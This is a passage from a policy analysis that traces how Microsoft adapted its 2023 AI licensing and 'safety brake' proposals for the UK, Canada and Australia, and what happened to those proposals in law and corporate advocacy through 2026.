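- The UK edition calls for safety brakes "before the formal AI regulations come into force", although the government was not planning any.
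- In the European chapter, Smith warned about deepfakes and then wrote "In tackling this issue". Microsoft deleted the warning from the Canada edition and kept the phrase, so it is no longer clear what the issue is.
- The governance chapters for Canada and the UK both refer to Microsoft's "AI Assessment Program". Its name was the AI Assurance Program, which both editions get right elsewhere.

These slips show that Microsoft worked from shared text and checked it badly. They are weak evidence about whether the proposals suited each country, because details such as a plane's departure city have no bearing on AI policy. A company that wants compatible rules across borders also has good reason to ask every government for much the same thing. Changes to the requests themselves are better evidence of how far Microsoft adapted its proposals to each country.

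| Passage | European chapter | Canada edition | UK edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local policy discussed | Draft AI Act | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | White paper |
| Laws requiring safety brakes | "would" | "could" | "would" |
| Audits for government suppliers | Suggested | Suggested | Not mentioned |
| Know-your-customer rules | Missing from the Act but "key" to it | Missing from the bill but "key" to it | An approach that "can apply to AI" |
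| Licences for models in a G7 code | Requested | Requested | Requested |
| New domestic agency | None | None | None |

The differences between the editions do not match local policy very well. Canada was already writing an AI law, so it was a natural place to ask firmly for compulsory brakes, but the Canadian edition's wording is weaker than the UK edition's, even though the UK had no bill. The UK edition is also the only one that leaves out purchasing rules, which would have suited the UK particularly well because a government can usually change what it asks of suppliers without passing an AI law.

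Microsoft clearly read the white paper and the Canadian bill. The UK passage on existing regulators is specific, and its request for attention to the other two layers addresses a real gap in British policy. But Microsoft adapted its descriptions of each government's plans much more than its own requests.

### Responses in the UK and Canada

Direct responses to the UK edition came from the trade press. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"* adds that "regulation needs fixing". The article lists the five recommendations and the investment, quotes only Microsoft executives and does not mention licences. In a later opinion piece for the same site, *The UK needs to look inward on AI legislation*, Fitzmaurice argues that Britain needs to do more on legislation. He cites Microsoft's request for wider safety controls as a sign that even the biggest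 companies think so. He appears to mean the UK edition but does not name it. He treats Microsoft's support for regulation as a reason to regulate, without considering whether the company might benefit.

In early December, about two months before the edition came out, the business advisory group Trachet called the investment a "significant step" and urged legislators to address the risks of AI, in Professional Paraplanner's *Roadmap needed of UK’s AI ambitions* (2023).

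British institutions were debating the same questions that winter, though not in reply to Microsoft. A House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies raced to dominate the market, according to SCL's summary of its report, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee also thought the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. Its concern about capture applies to licences proposed by a large cloud company, but the summary does not mention Microsoft's plan. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches the effects of AI on society, commented on the government's response to its white paper consultation. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, credited ministers with strengthening an "initially light-touch approach" because of general-purpose AI.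 His comment leans towards Microsoft's point about models but does not endorse its licences.

No named reply to the Canada edition has been found. Canadian MPs questioned Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta about the bill on 7 February 2024, ten weeks after the edition appeared. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024) records an opening statement by Amanda Craig, a senior director of public policy at Microsoft, that was much more critical than the edition. She said the bill applied its rules "too broadly", with the same obligations for an AI that decides on mortgages as for one that plans delivery routes, and for facial recognition as for a restaurant chain's stock management. She also objected to the criminal penalties, and cited a law firm's list of 11 ways in which Canada's proposals went further than the EU's.

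Craig did not mention licences, safety brakes or know-your-customer rules in that statement. She had only five minutes and offered to send written recommendations, so the omission does not show that Microsoft had dropped them. Her argument was also compatible with licensing only a handful of highly capable models. But Microsoft had called know-your-customer rules key to the bill in November, and the committee she was addressing could have added them.

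The minister's amendments explain at least some of the change in tone. Rachel Curran of Meta told the committee that her company was concerned about the amendments, not the original bill. Craig likewise asked for changes to the amendments, including the rules for general-purpose systems, and said the bill could still move forward quickly, according to an exchange published by openparliament.ca, which tracks Canada's Parliament.

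Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, complained that the bill had originally left almost everything except the penalties to later regulations, and he thought its rules for general-purpose AI could reach as far as a seafood company's software for telling clams from scallops. Other MPs pressed the companies. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party said Parliament could either trust a somewhat vague bill or trust companies to operate without a law, perhaps for five years. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked about a federal register in which companies would have to list their large generative models and explain how they would reduce the risks. Nicole Foster of Amazon replied that a register would not be an effective way to judge whether a system worked properly for a particular use. A register is less strict than a licence, but her objection applies to both, because approving a model in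 advance will miss much of the danger if that danger depends on how people use it.

In *Submission on Bill C 27*, Professor Gillian Hadfield suggested that the government instead license private regulators, which would compete to make sure that AI companies met targets set by the state. Public officials would still decide what counted as safe enough, but they would not need the staff to examine every model themselves. Hadfield was responding to the bill, not to Microsoft, but her plan addresses the practical problem of who would have the expertise to do the checking, which Microsoft's chapter leaves open.

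## Australia and the fate of the proposals up to 2026

Microsoft does not seem to have published a "Governing AI" paper for Australia, although it had good opportunities to do so. The Australian government opened a consultation on AI rules in June 2023, soon after the global paper came out, and a Senate committee held an inquiry into AI in 2024. Microsoft contributed to both, and in 2026 it published two Australian "blueprints" of a different kind.

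### The 2023 consultation and the Senate inquiry

The consultation drew more than 500 submissions. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023), which made its own submission, summarised a sample and reported one request from Microsoft. The company wanted foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, to be defined more specifically, as a narrow class that companies do not deploy directly to users. This fits Microsoft's proposal to require licences for only a few models, since a licensing regime needs a clear boundary. But a company that simply wanted less regulation could have made the same request, and HSF Kramer did not mention licences or safety brakes in its account of Microsoft's views.

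According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI recommended that Australia introduce registration and licensing for future generations of foundation models, with voluntary commitments in the meantime. The government therefore heard the idea from Microsoft's partner, whether or not Microsoft raised it too. Tom Daemen, Microsoft's legal chief for Australia and New Zealand, told the Australian Financial Review that the country was moving towards a "goldilocks" approach, presumably meaning neither too much regulation nor too little.

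The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote in its submission that the government's plan did not address the new risks to public safety from the most powerful, or "frontier", models. This supports Microsoft's case for treating such models separately, though the institute was responding to the government and not to Microsoft.

Microsoft sent the Senate inquiry a written submission, appeared at a hearing on 16 August 2024 and answered further questions from the Greens senator David Shoebridge two weeks later, according to *Appendix 1*, the Parliament of Australia's list of the inquiry's evidence. Swan (2024), in *AI Chatbot Interrupts Google Executives at Senate Hearing*, reported that senators asked Microsoft about energy and that Steven Worrall, its managing director in Australia, conceded that AI models were "far heavier consumers of power" than earlier cloud services.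 Three days later, Worrall (2024), in *What Microsoft Boss Learned from a Senate Grilling on AI*, wrote that Australia had benefited most from technology when companies worked with legislators "to get the settings right". Swan does not mention licences or safety brakes, but Microsoft may have covered them in its written evidence.

In its final report that November, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) recommended a new economy-wide law for high-risk AI. It wanted the law to list general-purpose models, including large language models, as high-risk. Their developers would face stricter requirements on testing, transparency and accountability, but the committee did not recommend a licence.

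Microsoft also wanted rules for models themselves, but only for highly capable ones. The committee's wording could also cover a small language model that a startup had trained cheaply. The committee dismissed complaints about the burden, reasoning that any firm with the resources to develop these models could afford to comply. That is plainly true of Microsoft and Google, but less so of the startup. The committee was most critical of Amazon, Google and Meta, which it accused of evading questions about their training data.

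Researchers who gave evidence to the inquiry offered alternatives to licensing. The Kingston AI Group, a group of Australian AI professors, proposed a national audit body to hold companies to the claims they make about their products. It argued that Australia could do this more easily than regulate an industry based largely overseas. The proposal was a practical way to deal with models trained abroad, a problem that Microsoft's India and Japan editions had left open. Good Ancestors Policy, a research and advocacy group, cited a survey in which compulsory audits before release ranked second among the public's priorities for AI. Such audits would resemble the testing that Microsoft wanted as a condition of a licence, although an auditor might have no power to block a release.

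Unions, including the Australian Council of Trade Unions, also sent submissions. The committee recommended that the definition of high-risk AI include uses that affect people's rights at work, and that the government consult workers and their organisations. No union or researcher is known to have replied directly to Microsoft's licensing proposal, which is unsurprising if Microsoft did not push for it in Australia.

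The government had been considering compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, which the new law would have put into effect. Later in 2024, Worrall wrote in Microsoft's *AI for Australia* that the company was "working collaboratively" with the department drafting them. But the government chose in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to study the risks. The Australian Government (2026) opened its reply to the Senate committee by comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

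### The Australian "blueprints" of 2026

Jane Livesey, Microsoft's president for Australia and New Zealand, wrote the company's two Australian posts from 2026 and did not ask for licences, safety brakes or a new regulator in either.

*Seizing Australia's AI opportunity*, Livesey's April post, is mostly about Microsoft's contribution to the economy. She reported an estimate, from a study Microsoft commissioned, that the company generated A$36 billion of economic activity in a year. The "blueprint" in the post's subtitle is something each organisation should write for itself. She urged business leaders to "develop your AI blueprint" and invest in their staff's skills. She also praised the National AI Plan.

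In July, Livesey wrote *A blueprint for Australia's success in the AI era* in reply to a speech by the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese. She supported "a single national framework" for AI, coordinated centrally, and argued that it would give businesses more certainty and make standards consistent. Such a framework could include licences, but she didn't say what rules it should contain. She also repeated Microsoft's promise to invest A$25 billion in Australian digital infrastructure by the end of 2029.

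A memorandum that Microsoft and the Australian Government signed on 23 April 2026 contains the closest match to the 2023 proposals (Australian Government, 2026). Microsoft agreed to exchange technical knowledge with the AI Safety Institute, including methods of testing for high-risk capabilities. Under Microsoft's 2023 plan, such tests would have helped a regulator decide whether to license a model, whereas in Australia they inform research. The memorandum has no legal effect.

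Microsoft also agreed to meet the government's expectations for datacentres, which Livesey said include supporting the energy transition, using water responsibly and investing in local jobs. The global paper's conditions for a licensed AI datacentre, by contrast, were about keeping powerful models secure and being able to shut down a dangerous system. Microsoft was by then building datacentres in Australia on a very large scale, so the memorandum would have been an obvious place to offer a second safety brake, but the company did not offer one.

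Microsoft reached an agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions to give employees a say in how their workplaces adopt AI. The agreement addresses one of the concerns in the Senate report but has little to do with the risks that Microsoft wanted to control through licences.

### Licences and brakes in law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the law that most resembles Microsoft's proposals, though it does not license models. It puts general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in a special class, and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also add models for other reasons, such as their capabilities or their number of users. The Act therefore combines a compute threshold with a judgement about capability, much as Microsoft had suggested.

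A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. It must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from attack and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. They cover much of what Microsoft wanted from a licence holder, but the Act does not require permission before release or a licence for the datacentre that hosts the model. The Commission can restrict or recall a model after its release.

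The Act also requires something like a safety brake. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The requirement for a safe state covers the fallback that was missing from Microsoft's four steps.

The Act may not cover the grid-balancing system, though. For critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers AI used as a "safety component" in managing traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, such components protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, as with systems that monitor water pressure. An AI that balances the whole grid arguably is necessary, so the stop requirement may not apply to it. Microsoft's definition clearly included it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed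 postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

There is little reason to credit Microsoft with either rule. The Commission included the stop button in its first draft in April 2021, two years before the global paper. European Parliament committees voted for duties on foundation models on 11 May 2023, two weeks before the paper appeared. Microsoft may have influenced details during the later negotiations, but the similarity does not show that it did.

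The UK government came closer to Microsoft's position on models after Labour took office in 2024. The new government said it intended to introduce an AI bill and wanted requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Campaigners were still waiting for the bill two years later, and on 4 June 2026 a speaker in a Lords debate called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now" (Hansard, 2026). In November 2025, the government introduced a separate bill that would bring larger datacentres under cybersecurity regulation, but it does not single out those that host highly capable models.

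Microsoft had tied its proposed know-your-customer rules to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died with the rest of Bill C-27 when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In June 2025, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would avoid putting too much emphasis on regulation.

Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025. The law promotes research and use of AI, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate harms and give advice, but it has no penalties. It is closer to the preference for guidelines described in Microsoft's Japan edition than to the licences proposed there. Japan's screening of equipment for critical infrastructure, which began in May 2024, is meant to prevent outside interference and does not require a safety brake.

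India's electronics ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 and concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. But in February 2026 the government required online platforms to label AI-generated content, a rule similar to Microsoft's "know your content" proposal. The EU and China had already adopted labelling rules, so India had other examples to follow.

| Place | Main measure | Licence for highly capable models or their datacentres | Something like a safety brake |
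| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | No, but notification, testing and possible recall | A stop function for high-risk systems, with uncertain coverage of grid control |
| UK | Existing regulators; peers still calling for an AI bill in June 2026 | No | No general AI rule |
| Canada | AI bill died in January 2025 | No | No general AI rule |
| Japan | AI promotion law, May 2025 | No | No general AI rule |
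| India | Guidelines, November 2025 | No | No general AI rule |
| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | No | No general AI rule |

Governments may have acted since the dates in the table. Ordinary safety law in any of these places can also require industrial machinery to have an emergency stop, whether or not AI controls the machinery.

### What Microsoft asked for after the editions

Microsoft was still promoting licences after the India and Japan editions. In September 2023, Smith asked US senators to imagine a future "GPT-12" that would need a licence once it had been certified as safe, just as a new Boeing aircraft needs certification, according to KUOW's *Microsoft president asks Congress for AI regulation*. In October, Microsoft supported a coordinated global licensing regime in its response to the UK's AI safety summit, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response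 (Microsoft)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The latest clear request for licences found so far is in the UK edition of February 2024.

Later that year, Microsoft made seven recommendations to the next British government in *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which it presented as a plan for economic growth and better public services.

The change in tone was clearest in Washington. On 8 May 2025, Smith and Altman testified to a Senate committee with two other technology executives. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the four urged lawmakers to take a "hands-off approach". *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (Axios, 2025) reported that they pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support. Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency two years earlier, now said requiring developers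 to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Smith said the race with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

These reports are the best evidence that Microsoft had moved away from its 2023 position, because a hands-off approach is hard to reconcile with a licence for every highly capable model. However, they describe four executives together, and Smith did not agree with Altman about everything. When asked whether the country needed standards from NIST, Altman said no, though they could be helpful. Smith answered "Yes", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The first of Microsoft's five recommendations in 2023 had been to build on NIST's work.

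In February 2026, Microsoft executive Ginny Badanes gave evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records that she called the UK's approach a "sensible start" and asked for proportionate, risk-based regulation. She also praised the UK for distinguishing between rules for models and rules for their uses. Two years earlier, Microsoft had told the UK that models and datacentres needed more attention. The government had still not passed a law on highly capable models, but Badanes did not raise this when the chair asked her what needed to change.

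She was more definite about AI-generated content, and recommended combining visible and invisible watermarks with records of where a file came from, so that some evidence would survive if somebody removed the rest. Microsoft has kept promoting "know your content" more visibly than the other two parts of KY3C.

Content records appear again in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, a post for the India AI Impact Summit that month by Smith and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. They promised to help extend the records to several Indian languages. They wrote mainly about unequal access to AI, and said Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. They also announced training for two million Indian teachers and work on testing AI safety in Hindi and Tamil. They did not mention licences or safety brakes,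 although Smith had recommended both in the India edition.

Safety brakes came back in a weaker form in November 2026, when Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed, as did six countries: Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Of the countries for which Microsoft wrote separate editions, only Canada signed.

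The shutdown promise differs in scope from the 2023 safety brakes. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, opens with frontier models and the risks they carry across borders. Microsoft's original brakes would have been compulsory for AI that controls infrastructure, which could include a modest model used where failure would be dangerous. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

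Microsoft's Australian and Indian posts of 2026 do not mention its call for licences. This does not establish that the company has withdrawn the proposal, particularly since the posts were written to announce investments. Microsoft may have changed its mind, or it may have stopped asking because governments showed so little interest. A regulator that wanted to introduce licences could still quote Microsoft's pledge of support in the UK edition and ask the company whether it stands.
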